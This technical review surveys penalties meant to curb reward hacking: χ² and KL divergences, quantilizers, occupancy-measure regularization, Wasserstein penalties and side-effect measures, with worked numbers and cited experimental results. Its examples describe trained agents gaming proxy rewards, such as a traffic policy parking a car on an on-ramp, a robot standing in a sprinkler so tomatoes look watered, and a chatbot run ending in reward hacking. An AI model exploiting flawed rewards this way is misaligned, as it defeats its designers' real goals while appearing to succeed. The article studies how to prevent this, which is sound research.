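The cap also works for the t⁻¹·⁵ reward, where χ² failed, because it requires only that the average reward be finite. With q = 0.1, no policy within the cap can raise that average from 3 to more than 13.9. But the protection weakens as q shrinks. The score-threshold system that Kwa and colleagues analyzed is a quantilizer whose q approaches zero as the threshold rises, and it failed when errors were heavy-tailed.

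For tasks with many steps, the cap has to apply to the whole sequence of actions. If each of 20 steps could become twice as likely, the full sequence could become about a million times as likely.

Carey shows that if the hidden part of the reward can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only pure imitation has a guarantee. Carey also trained approximate quantilizers on human play in three games with misleading rewards. The quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than reinforcement learning on the proxy in all three games, but substantially outperformed plain imitation in only one, a hopping-robot task at q = 0.01. In video pinball, the only game where the guarantee applied, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

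### What the restraint costs

A policy held this close to its reference can't do much that the reference almost never does. Suppose a model gets each step of a 20-step task right half the time, and training raises this to 95%. Its success rate on the whole task rises from one in a million to 36%. KL adds across independent steps, for a total of 9.9 nats, which is within the target that Ziegler and colleagues used for cheerful text. The quantity 1 + χ² multiplies across steps, reaching about 142,000. A χ² penalty strong enough to stop a one-in-a-million exploit would also stop this improvement.

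χ² is therefore most useful when the reference is already capable. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a broader objection to limiting optimization, citing Taylor's work. It expects the loss of performance to be too large for the method to be a cost-effective safety measure.

The mean-shift bound is also weak at ordinary training distances. χ² is always at least e^KL − 1, so it is at least 402 for a policy 6 nats from the reference and at least 22,000 for one at 10 nats. The bound then allows errors to raise the average reward by 20 standard deviations in the first case and 148 in the second. It is much tighter at short distances, but the choice of penalty matters less there. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) finds that KL is worse than χ² in the worst case, but that the two stay close when the policy can't move far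 from the reference.

Choosing β is difficult too. The guarantee is strongest when β is √(V/χ*²), which depends on the size of the reward errors and on how far a good policy is from the reference. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose the best β from the data. They offer a default proportional to 1/√n, but regret then grows in proportion to coverage rather than to its square root.

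Estimating χ² from samples is noisy for the same reason it penalizes exploits heavily. In the t⁻³ example with a threshold of a million, the policy gives extreme responses once in 100,000 attempts, each with a density ratio of 10¹³. A batch of 1,000 responses will miss them 99% of the time and give an estimate near zero, when the true χ² is 100 million. For training with a separate reward model, Huang's team proposes replacing the ratio t in the penalty with t/(1 + ηt), which never exceeds 1/η. With η = β/(8R), the largest penalty on a response is eight times the largest reward, which is enough to outweigh any error within the reward's range.

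## Should the penalty compare actions or the states they lead to?

For agents that act over many steps, penalizing changes in the states they visit worked better in the main experiments than penalizing changes in their action probabilities. The choice between χ² and KL made a smaller and less consistent difference. For a chatbot that answers once, comparing states and comparing actions are equivalent.

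### How small changes add up

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied insulin dosing for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measured the patient's health risk, while the proxy reward put more weight on the cost of insulin. One policy's action probabilities stayed close to the reference policy's, and it tended to give only slightly less insulin at each step. The shortfall added up, and the patient's glucose usually ended far outside the healthy range.

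Occupancy measures capture this difference. For a state s and an action a, the formula is

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[Σ γᵗ · 1{s_t = s and a_t = a}]

The sum runs over time steps t, and the indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. A policy's average discounted reward is the average of the reward over this distribution, so it is the same for any two policies with the same occupancy measure, whatever the reward function.

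In a simplified version of the insulin problem, suppose one skipped dose leaves the patient's glucose too high for the rest of the run. While glucose is healthy, the reference skips 1% of doses and the trained policy skips 2%. With γ = 0.99, the share of time with high glucose is 50% under the reference and 66% under the trained policy. The reverse KL between the action probabilities, averaged over the run, is 0.0013 nats, while the reverse KL between the shares of time in each state is 0.057 nats, about 43 times as large.

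The gap widens over longer runs. If the first policy skips 0.1% of doses, the second skips 0.2%, and γ = 0.999, the share of time with high glucose still rises from 50% under the first to about 67% under the second, but the average action KL falls to 0.00013 nats.

### What makes a proxy reward reasonable

A penalty can't help if the proxy reward is unrelated to the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore require the two rewards to have a positive correlation, r, over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They call a proxy that meets this condition r-correlated, and they define reward hacking as a policy optimized for such a proxy earning less true reward than the reference policy.

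One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. The proxy reward is average speed, and the true reward is based on commute times. When everyone drives normally, faster traffic means shorter commutes, so the two rewards are correlated. A policy optimized for speed parks a car on the on-ramp, so highway traffic moves freely while the cars behind the parked one wait indefinitely.

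The definition allows the rewards to disagree completely where the reference policy never goes. It also covers learned reward models. If a model's mean squared error over the reference policy's behavior is at most ε times the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 1 − ε.

### A lower bound on true reward

Let Z be the true reward and Z̃ the proxy reward, each shifted and scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference. We can split the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a residual e:

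Z̃ = r·Z + e

The residual has a mean of 0 under the reference and no correlation with Z, because E_ref[eZ] = r − r = 0. Since Z̃ has a variance of 1 and r·Z accounts for r² of it, e has a variance of 1 − r². Averaging over the trained policy's states and actions gives

E_π[Z̃] = r·E_π[Z] + E_π[e]

By the Cauchy–Schwarz step from the previous section, the last term is at most √((1 − r²)·χ²), where χ² now compares occupancy measures. Rearranging gives the main bound:

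E_π[Z] ≥ (1/r) · [E_π[Z̃] − √((1 − r²)·χ²)]

The left side is the gain in true reward over the reference, in standard deviations. This suggests subtracting β√χ² from the proxy reward, where β is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation under the reference.

Suppose r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and the policy raises the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations. The true reward then rises by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 ≈ 0.38 standard deviations. If the proxy rises by only 0.5, the bound is negative, so the true reward may have fallen.

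Cauchy–Schwarz also limits the proxy gain to √χ². The bound is therefore positive only if the policy achieves more than √(1 − r²) of the largest proxy gain possible at its distance. That threshold is 60% for r = 0.8 and 95% for r = 0.3, so a weak proxy leaves little room for guaranteed improvement.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculated the worst case over all true rewards with the same correlation. Writing p for the proxy gain, their bound is

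E_π[Z] ≥ r·p − √(1 − r²)·√(χ² − p²)

The newer bound guarantees larger gains for the same policies: 0.46 instead of 0.38 in the first example. But both bounds become positive at the same point, when p² > (1 − r²)·χ².

Neither bound guarantees that training can improve on the reference. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case where some policy earns more proxy and true reward without visiting any new state-action pairs, yet their bound never rises above zero. Part of the variation in reward in this case comes from starting states that the agent can't choose, so no policy reaches the threshold. The guarantee also requires that the policy visit only state-action pairs that the reference visits. Designers have to know r too, and they can't calculate it without some measurements of true reward.

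### Why action penalties have no such guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no f-divergence between action probabilities gives the same protection in every environment. No matter how the designer scales the penalty, there is an environment with an r-correlated proxy where some policy scores higher than the reference policy on the penalized objective but earns less true reward.

The construction resembles the example with skipped doses. Suppose the proxy reward is higher when glucose is high, the true reward is higher when glucose is healthy, and the two rewards agree in other situations that the policy can't affect, which makes them correlated overall. Skipping twice as many doses then raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. As γ approaches 1 and skipped doses become rarer, the average action penalty shrinks toward zero while the proxy gain stays about the same, so the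 gain eventually exceeds the penalty.

In the proof, the environment is chosen after the penalty is fixed, so a designer could still make an action penalty strong enough for one particular environment, and for KL we can work out how strong. The probability of a complete history is the product of the agent's action probabilities and the environment's response probabilities. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the density ratio. The KL between the occupancy measures of histories is therefore the discounted sum of the action KLs, which is 1/(1 − γ) times their average. Grouping histories that end in the same state cannot increase this KL.

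In the first insulin example, the sum is 0.13 nats, which is more than the divergence of 0.057 nats between state occupancies. Multiplying the average action penalty by 100 would therefore cover the shift in states. But it would also penalize changes that make no difference to the patient, such as giving the same total dose on a slightly different schedule.

### Estimating the difference in visited states

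Software can calculate action probabilities directly, but occupancy measures also depend on how the environment responds. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate their ratio with a discriminator, a second network trained to tell the trained policy's state-action pairs from the reference's. Its output d(s, a) minimizes

E_π[ln(1 + e^−d)] + E_ref[ln(1 + e^d)]

The discriminator's best possible output is d = ln(μ_π/μ_ref), so e^d estimates the density ratio. The average of e^d − 1 over the trained policy's behavior estimates χ². The algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), subtracts β·e^d/√χ² from the proxy reward at each step, updates the policy, and retrains the discriminator.

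Very large ratios made this unstable, so the team capped the penalty and dropped the highest and lowest 1% of values when estimating χ². Without the cap, training crashed with numerical errors. These fixes weaken the penalty on behavior that the reference almost never shows, which is where χ² is supposed to be strictest.

The discriminator matched the true log ratio well in a test on the glucose task. But Liu and colleagues found that the original method trained the discriminator too little, and that some policies still visited state-action pairs the reference never visited. More training reduced these visits and improved worst-case performance, but it lengthened a glucose run from about 7 hours to 37.

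### Results in five environments

Besides the glucose and traffic tasks, Laidlaw's team tested a pandemic simulator, a small grid world and a chatbot. In the pandemic simulator, the agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy reward omits the political downsides of lockdowns. In the grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, and every tomato looks watered to the robot when it stands in a sprinkler.

The table shows the median true reward over five random seeds, with standard deviations. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose scores are in thousands. The penalty strengths are those that gave the best true reward.

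| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, KL | −1.33 ± 0.05 | −12.20 ± 0.06 | −73.4 ± 8.3 | 6.33 ± 0.11 |
| Actions, χ² | −1.29 ± 0.10 | −12.29 ± 0.05 | −74.8 ± 11.8 | 6.24 ± 0.09 |
| States, KL | −1.34 ± 22.6 | −10.24 ± 0.54 | −58.4 ± 3.4 | 7.62 ± 0.06 |
| States, χ² | −2.18 ± 0.38 | −10.68 ± 0.15 | −54.7 ± 1.0 | 9.07 ± 0.06 |
| State-action pairs, KL | −1.25 ± 0.06 | −11.73 ± 0.19 | −48.9 ± 0.5 | 7.32 ± 0.28 |
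| State-action pairs, χ² | −1.15 ± 0.05 | −11.17 ± 0.17 | −47.6 ± 0.6 | 9.17 ± 0.11 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 ± 3.53 | −29.57 ± 6.86 | −599.0 ± 1.6 | 2.35 ± 0.14 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 ± 0.11 | −2.65 ± 0.83 | −43.4 ± 0.8 | 8.54 ± 0.12 |

(For the two tomato results with KL on occupancy, the paper's summary gives 7.07 and 6.86, but its full results include the better scores shown here.)

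In the median run, every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. Switching from actions to state-action pairs improved the median in all eight matched comparisons, although the gains in traffic were small. Switching from KL to χ² improved it in seven of twelve. On the glucose task, comparing state-action pairs instead of actions improved the result by about 25 points, while χ² beat KL by only 1.3 points when both compared state-action pairs. Neither action penalty improved on the reference in that task.

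Comparing states alone was less reliable. In traffic, χ² on states barely beat the reference and did worse than either action penalty. KL on states had a good median there, but its very large standard deviation shows that at least one run failed badly. In the pandemic simulator, KL on states did best, though its lead over χ² on states was smaller than its standard deviation. KL on states closed only about a fifth of the gap between the reference and the policy trained on the true reward.

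These scores depend on using the true reward to choose β, and designers usually can't measure that reward well enough to do this. On the glucose task, raising the χ² penalty on state-action pairs to five times its best strength lowered the score from −47.5 to −113.3, far below the reference policy's score. A very strong penalty should return the policy to the reference, so imperfect training probably caused part of this drop.

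### Why the choice disappears for a single answer

A chatbot that answers one prompt doesn't influence which prompt it receives, so the occupancy of a prompt x and response y is p(x)·π(y|x), where p(x) is the probability of the prompt. Since p(x) cancels in the density ratio, comparing occupancy measures gives the same divergence as comparing responses. For KL, the two divergences are also equal when each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each partial response.

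The chatbot experiment therefore tested only χ² and KL. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model against a 70-million-parameter reward model and scored the results with an 8-billion-parameter reward model. The median scores were 16.94 ± 0.07 for χ² and 16.81 ± 0.27 for KL, compared with 16.37 for the reference model and 9.16 for training without a penalty. When GPT-4o mini judged the trained models against the reference, the χ² models won between 52% and 54% of the time. The KL models' win rates ranged from 12% to 54%, because one of the five runs ended in reward hacking. The medians are close, so the main advantage of χ² here was that its results varied less between runs.

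The "KL" in this experiment was probably forward KL rather than the usual reverse KL. The team put the k3 estimator in the loss, and Tang and Munos showed that doing this penalizes forward KL. The χ² term was π/π_ref + π_ref/π − 2. Differentiating it on fresh samples gives, on average, half the χ² gradient plus the full forward KL gradient. If the software differentiated both terms directly, the experiment compared forward KL with a mixture of forward KL and χ².

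Laidlaw and colleagues expect comparing actions and comparing states to give different results when language models hold longer conversations or use tools. Whether they do depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the full transcript, the cancellation described above still applies, and the KL between transcripts is the sum of the action KLs. The results differ when the state doesn't record how the agent reached it, for example when the state is only the contents of a disk.

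### When the reference is weak

An occupancy penalty keeps the agent near states the reference visits, so it works best when those states are good. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) tested these penalties in the same four environments, leaving out the chatbot. The glucose and traffic references imitated only a few demonstrations, and the tomato reference had learned to water only some of the tomatoes. When the reference performs poorly, a strong penalty preserves its poor behavior, while a weak penalty permits reward hacking.

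An alternative, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), corrects the proxy reward itself. It trains a policy on the current proxy, has a judge compare that policy's behavior with the reference policy's, and learns a correction from the judge's preferences. The correction mostly lowers rewards that were too high. PBRR uses the reference policy only for comparison and doesn't try to keep the trained policy close to it. Replacing the reference with a randomly initialized policy barely changed performance.

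PBRR outperformed the best occupancy penalty in all four environments, even though the team used the true reward to choose that penalty. But PBRR had much more information about the true reward. It received between 361 and 6,241 simulated preferences per round, depending on the environment, while the penalty learned from none. The direct comparison also used only three seeds. The team later ran six more seeds for PBRR and the other methods that learn from preferences, but not for the penalty alone. Two of those other methods also used an occupancy penalty. In this larger comparison, PBRR significantly beat every other method in at least one round in each environment except traffic.

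This study gives little support for preferring χ² to KL. In its search for the best penalty, KL on state-action pairs performed best in both glucose and traffic, whereas χ² had performed best in both in Laidlaw's experiments. The two studies used different references and training lengths, so the better divergence may depend on those details.

### Language-model agents

Recent work on language-model agents often measures shifts in visited states but controls them through actions. *TeamTR* (2026) and *SAT* (2026), which both train teams of language models, use the same bound. If some quantity always lies between −1 and 1, its average over visited states can change by at most

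2γ/(1 − γ) × the largest change in action probabilities at any state

Here the change in action probabilities is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences. *SAT* then caps the KL between each updated agent and its current version at every state. With γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 198. In the insulin example, the action probabilities change by one percentage point, so the bound allows a change of 1.98 out of a possible 2, while the actual change is at most 0.33. A cap on actions must therefore be extremely tight before this bound is useful for a long task.

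*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separates the time scale of tokens from that of turns. Within a turn, each token extends the text, and the environment responds only after the turn ends. The paper's proof bounds how far the distribution of partial outputs can shift within one turn, given the same history.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) changes the states used in training instead of adding a penalty. An agent that imitates a teacher can make small errors that lead to situations missing from the teacher's examples. In this method, the teacher and the agent take turns acting, so the agent reaches such situations during training and learns from the teacher how to recover. Software-engineering agents with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters performed better with this training than with ordinary imitation or GRPO. The result supports paying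 attention to the states an agent visits, but the method was meant to improve task performance, not to protect against a flawed reward. No one appears to have tested a penalty that compares the files or accounts a language-model agent changes with those its reference would change.

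## What changes when the distance knows which outputs are similar?

Unlike an f-divergence penalty, a Wasserstein penalty can penalize a change of meaning heavily while barely penalizing a change of wording. How well this works depends on the distances that designers assign between outputs.

*Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a chatbot naming what is in a picture of a cat. Suppose the reference policy gives "cat" a probability of 90% and "kitten" and "table" 5% each. One trained policy swaps the probabilities of "cat" and "kitten", and another swaps those of "cat" and "table". Let the distance between the words "cat" and "kitten" be 0.1, and the distance from either word to "table" be 1.

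| Distance from the reference | Mostly "kitten" | Mostly "table" |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 2.46 | 2.46 |
| Forward KL | 2.46 | 2.46 |
| χ² | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Wasserstein | 0.085 | 0.85 |

Both swaps produce the same density ratios at the same reference probabilities, so every f-divergence is the same for both. The Wasserstein distance is ten times as large for "table".

### A transport calculation and its dual

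Now suppose the trained policy says "cat" 50% of the time, "kitten" 30% and "table" 20%. Compared with the reference, "cat" has lost 0.40 of the probability, "kitten" has gained 0.25 and "table" has gained 0.15. Moving the probability directly costs

0.25 × 0.1 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.175

We can check that no plan has a lower cost by giving each word a score, where the scores of two words differ by at most the cost of replacing one with the other. Moving probability then can't raise the average score by more than the cost of the move. With scores of 0 for "cat", 0.1 for "kitten" and 1 for "table", the average rises by exactly 0.175, so every plan has a cost of at least 0.175. The dual problem is to find the scores that give the highest lower bound on the cost.

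The same argument limits reward errors. Let e(y) again be the reward error, and suppose that |e(y) − e(y′)| ≤ L·c(y, y′) for every pair of responses, so that similar responses have similar errors. Then

E_π[e] − E_ref[e] ≤ L·W(π, π_ref)

where W is the Wasserstein distance. If β is at least L, any policy that beats the reference on the penalized objective also has a higher true reward. Unlike the χ² bound, this one doesn't depend on the variance of the errors.

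Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, prove a related result, that maximizing the penalized reward is equivalent to preparing for the worst error that meets this condition. They didn't test whether real reward errors meet it. The equivalence is exact only if the costs obey the triangle inequality. The cosine distance in their experiments doesn't, but the bound above still holds.

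### An all-or-nothing target

The Wasserstein target behaves very differently from the targets of f-divergences. Both the reward and the cost add up over the amounts of probability moved, so the best destination for each reference response y′ doesn't depend on the others. It is the response y that maximizes

r(y) − β·c(y, y′)

In example A, suppose the wrong answer is 0.5 away from the standard correct answer and 0.8 away from the unusual one. At β = 1, the wrong answer's entire 70% probability moves to the standard answer, which ends up with 95%. If the two distances were reversed, the unusual answer would end up with 75%. Equally rewarded answers therefore don't keep their reference odds. When β exceeds 2, no probability moves.

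In example B, the reference gives a flawed response one time in a million, and that response mistakenly receives a reward of 10. Even if it is at distance 1 from every ordinary response, the penalty for moving probability to it is only 0.5 at β = 0.5, so the target always gives the flawed response. The result would be the same if the reference never gave it. Preventing this requires β above 10, but then the wrong answer in example A would change only if a correct one lay within 0.1 of it.

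### Wasserstein Policy Regularization, step by step

Na and colleagues built a training method, Wasserstein Policy Regularization (WPR), that compares next-token probabilities after each partial response. It weights each replacement of one token with another by the straight-line distance between their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. The embeddings come from the supervised model that also serves as the reference, and they stay fixed during training. *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models* (2025) supports using embeddings to compare tokens, since its cluster analysis found that they contain a range of semantic information.

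Finding the cheapest plan exactly would be too slow for a whole vocabulary, so WPR favors plans that spread probability a little. It minimizes

Σ γ(y, y′)·c(y, y′) − H(γ)/λ

where γ is the transport plan and H is its entropy. The minimum is the Sinkhorn distance, which approaches the Wasserstein distance as λ grows. The best plan has the form

γ(y, y′) = u(y)·exp(−λ·c(y, y′))·v(y′)

To find u and v, the Sinkhorn algorithm starts with every value at 1. It then alternates between setting u so that the plan's totals match the trained policy and setting v so that they match the reference. Each adjustment disturbs the other set of totals, but less each time.

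Suppose the reference says "cat" 90% of the time and "kitten" 10%, and the trained policy splits evenly between them. With a cost of 0.1 and λ = 10, u is 0.366 for both words after the first round. After the second, it is 0.267 for "cat" and 0.580 for "kitten". After the fourth, the values are 0.259 and 0.598, by which point they have nearly settled.

The penalty on a token is β·φ, where φ = ln(u)/λ. φ is −0.135 for "cat" and −0.051 for "kitten", a difference of 0.084, which is close to the 0.1 difference without smoothing. WPR subtracts this penalty from the reward and trains with PPO. This works because φ is the slope of the smoothed distance as the token's probability changes. *Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Distance Regularisation, with Applications to Multipolicy Learning* (2018) used the same fact in an earlier algorithm.

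The WPR paper prints φ with a minus sign, which would give "kitten" a smaller penalty than "cat", but its derivation gives a plus. The measured penalties rose with the KL penalty (correlation 0.917), so the minus sign is probably a misprint. The paper also treats the rest of the distance as a constant. This is valid for the gradient at a single position. For whole responses the method is only approximate, because the omitted terms depend on earlier tokens, which the policy also chooses.

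Smoothing introduces its own error. If the reference always produced "cat", the policy with the lowest smoothed distance from it at λ = 10 would still produce "kitten" 27% of the time. At λ = 100, which Na and colleagues used, that share falls below 0.01% for the same transport cost between the two words.

Two shortcuts make the calculation practical. WPR stores distances only for each token's 512 nearest neighbors and treats all other tokens as infinitely far away. At each position, it keeps the 128 most likely tokens under each policy plus the sampled token, and pools the rest into a single dummy token. Training took 2.5% longer than with reverse KL, and peak memory rose from 64 to 79 gigabytes.

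### Seven penalties on one model

In the main experiment, the team trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, to summarize Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and to give helpful answers in dialogue. GPT-4o compared the models' responses on 50 randomly chosen prompts, and the team repeated this five times. The table gives win rates against the supervised model and against the model trained with reverse KL.

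| Penalty | Summaries, vs. supervised | Summaries, vs. reverse KL | Dialogue, vs. supervised | Dialogue, vs. reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 84.8% | – | 82.8% | – |
| Forward KL | 31.6% | 4.0% | 80.8% | 56.4% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 54.0% | 20.4% | 74.4% | 42.4% |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 72.4% | 30.4% | 79.2% | 52.4% |
| Total variation | 36.4% | 5.2% | 74.8% | 37.6% |
| χ² | 90.4% | 54.0% | 79.6% | 34.4% |
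| Wasserstein | 92.4% | 60.8% | 85.2% | 61.6% |

Wasserstein came first in every column, but its two-point lead over χ² on summaries against the supervised model is within sampling error. The other rankings changed greatly between tasks. χ² was second on summaries and last in dialogue against reverse KL, while forward KL was last on summaries and second in dialogue.

An implementation problem may explain some of these results. For each f-divergence, the paper subtracts the penalty β·(π_ref/π)·f(π/π_ref) from the reward. If the software treated this penalty as a constant when computing the gradient, as PPO normally does, the gradient would be correct only for reverse KL. For forward KL, the formula is the same as in Dual-Mix-PPO, where it can push the policy away from the reference. In the earlier two-response example, the χ² gradient would be about a third of its correct size. Forward KL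 did well only in dialogue, where its penalty was 500 times weaker (the best β was 0.0001, compared with 0.05 on summaries).

The comparison between Wasserstein and reverse KL doesn't have this problem. WPR also won 53.2% of comparisons against reverse KL on summaries using Gemma-7B, and 56.0% in dialogue using a small Qwen model. On 5,000 programming problems, WPR solved 8.8% on the first attempt, compared with 8.3% for reverse KL. The gains are modest, and the repeated evaluations measure variation in prompts and responses, not between training runs.

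It is also unclear whether similarity between tokens caused the gains. Using cosine distance as the cost gave a win rate of 64.4% against reverse KL on summaries, about the same as the standard version. Cutting the Sinkhorn rounds from 10 to 5 lowered the win rate to 32.8%, but raising them to 30 also lowered it, to 53.6%, even though more rounds should make the distance more accurate. The paper's ablations don't include the more direct test of shuffling the embeddings among the tokens, which would keep the algorithm the same but make the distances unrelated to meaning.

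The team also didn't test for reward hacking. They didn't compare the proxy reward with an independent measure of quality as optimization increased, so the win rates don't show whether WPR delays overoptimization.

### Choosing among complete responses

Best-of-n sampling provides a more direct test. In *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues (2024) add a Wasserstein penalty when choosing among a model's responses. In their example, KL treats "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" as completely different responses.

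If the system always gives response y, all the probability in the N sampled responses has to move to y. The Wasserstein distance is then just an average, and the system picks the response with the highest

r(y) − β·(1/N)·Σ c(y, y′)

where the sum runs over the samples y′. The cost comes from a separate model that produces one embedding for a whole response. The penalty therefore favors typical responses. In most settings, the chosen responses had a lower proxy reward and a higher gold reward than those from ordinary best-of-n, which is what we would expect if the penalty reduces reward hacking.

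The follow-up by Ichihara and colleagues suggests that the benefit is usually small. They combined three sets of prompts with five proxy reward models and sampled 128 responses per prompt. Against ordinary best-of-n, the Wasserstein version won between 49.0% and 52.5% of comparisons in 13 of the 15 combinations. It won 62.2% and 57.1% in the other two, where the proxy's rank correlations with the gold reward were only 0.09 and 0.14. In the first of those, even a random response beat best-of-n 52.7% of the time.

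A simple rule that penalizes short responses beat the Wasserstein penalty in nine combinations and tied it in one, although the rule ignores meaning. The KL version never beat ordinary best-of-n. For a single response, reverse KL is −ln π_ref(y), which tends to grow with length, so the KL penalty favors short responses.

### Distances between physical actions

A robot's actions are often numbers, such as the forces its motors apply, so the distance between two actions has a physical meaning. In *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2019) compared penalties for systems that learn only from recorded data. They used four simulated robots to test two ways of calculating KL, the Wasserstein distance, and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which also takes similarity into account. Systems trained with each penalty did clearly better than the policy that produced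 the data, and no penalty was consistently best. The Wasserstein version needed a second network to estimate the distance, and its results appeared more sensitive to training settings.

In *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Regularization via Optimal Transport Maps*, Omura, Mukuta and colleagues (2025) found that the version with a second network was unstable on many tasks. Their alternative learns a map that shifts each recorded action to a new one, and penalizes the squared distance moved. Across nine movement tasks, it scored a total of 712, compared with 480 for the older version. But IQL, an existing method that both versions use to estimate future rewards, scored 692 without a Wasserstein penalty. Most of the improvement over the older version therefore only brought the new method level with IQL.

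*Provably Convergent Policy Optimization via Metric-aware Trust Region Methods* (2023) uses Wasserstein and Sinkhorn distances to define trust regions, not to penalize departure from a fixed reference.

Penalties based on similarity can also favor an action that the reference almost never takes. *BRAC+* (2021) shows that when the data contain two separate groups of actions and the policy can produce only one group, the policy closest to the data under MMD is centered between the two. If human drivers steer left or right around an obstacle, for example, the action in between is to drive straight into it. The same can happen with Wasserstein. In the earlier example with peaks at −3 and 3, a narrow bell curve centered at 0 has a Wasserstein distance of 2.2 from the data, compared with 3.0 for one centered on either peak.

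### Small distances with large consequences

A Wasserstein penalty gives little protection against an important change that moves the output only a short distance, such as a dropped "not" or a tenfold dose. Experiments with embeddings show that the distance can be short for such changes. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two long sentences that differed only by the words "very well" had a cosine similarity of 0.96, which rose to 0.98 after one of them was negated. In *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021), every model gave negated sentences and sentences with opposite terms a higher average similarity than pairs that experts had rated as highly similar, though the sample was small.

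Numbers cause similar problems. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested 13 embedding models on retrieving text with the right numerical details. Their average accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that numbers with shared digits often had more similar embeddings than numbers close in value.

Single words with opposite meanings can also lie close together, which matters more for WPR because it compares tokens. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) explains that embedding models learn from the contexts in which words appear, and that "hot" and "cold" appear in nearly identical ones, such as "the water is hot" and "the water is cold". *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) points out that the distances between token embeddings are the same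 in every context. Replacing one digit with another therefore counts as the same size of change in a page number as in a prescription.

None of these studies trained a policy to exploit such distances, so we can only reason about what an optimizer would do with them. Suppose a user asks whether two drugs are safe to take together. The reference correctly says "not safe" 95% of the time and "safe" 5%, and the reward model mistakenly prefers "safe" by 0.2. If the two responses are 0.02 apart, always saying "safe" has a Wasserstein distance of only 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019, so β must exceed 10 to prevent the change. At that strength, replacing a vague answer with a clear one 0.3 away would need to raise the reward by more than 3. A harmless paraphrase 0.02 away would incur the same penalty as the dangerous change, so adjusting β can't separate them. Reverse KL doesn't measure danger either, but it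 would be 3.0 nats for a policy that always says "safe", because the reference rarely does.

A better cost function could help, since embeddings contain more information than the distances between them reflect. *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings* (2020) found that word embeddings contain information that partly separates opposites from synonyms. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found a consistent signal for "not" in the text embeddings of models that handle images and text, though ordinary similarity scores reflected it poorly. Counter-fitting corrects embeddings by moving opposites apart and synonyms together, but it needs a list of those words in advance, and such a list wouldn't cover errors like a misplaced decimal point.

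## How do reachability and attainable-utility penalties measure change?

Reachability and attainable-utility penalties compare what an agent can still bring about with what it could have brought about from a baseline state. In the standard example in side-effects research, a robot must carry a box across a room, and a vase stands on the shortest path. If the reward depends only on speed, the robot breaks the vase.

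A penalty on action probabilities can make side effects more likely. Suppose the reference policy learned in rooms without vases and steps straight ahead 90% of the time. If a vase now stands in the way, the step that breaks it adds only ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.11 nats to a reverse-KL penalty. A harmless six-step detour adds about 18 nats if the reference takes each of those steps 5% of the time. An occupancy penalty would treat the broken vase as an unfamiliar state, but it would penalize an equally unfamiliar harmless state just as much.

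Forbidding every irreversible action would be too strict. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, point out that a robot can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. They therefore subtract a penalty from the reward, so that a large enough benefit can outweigh it:

r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here s_{t+1} is the state after the agent's action, s′_{t+1} is the baseline state, and d measures the change between them. The baseline could be, for example, the state the room would be in if the robot had done nothing.

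### Three measures

The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max E[γ_r^N]

where N is the number of steps from x to y, the maximum is over all policies, and γ_r is a discount factor of at most 1. If the trip takes ten steps and γ_r = 0.99, the reachability is about 0.90. If the trip is impossible, it is 0. With γ_r = 1, reachability is the highest probability of ever getting to y, so a slow route counts as much as a fast one.

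Unreachability measures how hard it has become to restore the baseline state:

d_UR(s; s′) = 1 − R(s; s′)

This penalty equals 1 as soon as the agent can't get back. Further damage adds nothing to it, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized the same as breaking one.

Relative reachability instead averages the loss over every state y in the set of states S:

d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0)

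Attainable utility replaces the states with n auxiliary reward functions, which can reward anything the designer likes:

d_AU(s; s′) = (1/n) Σ |V_i(s′) − V_i(s)|

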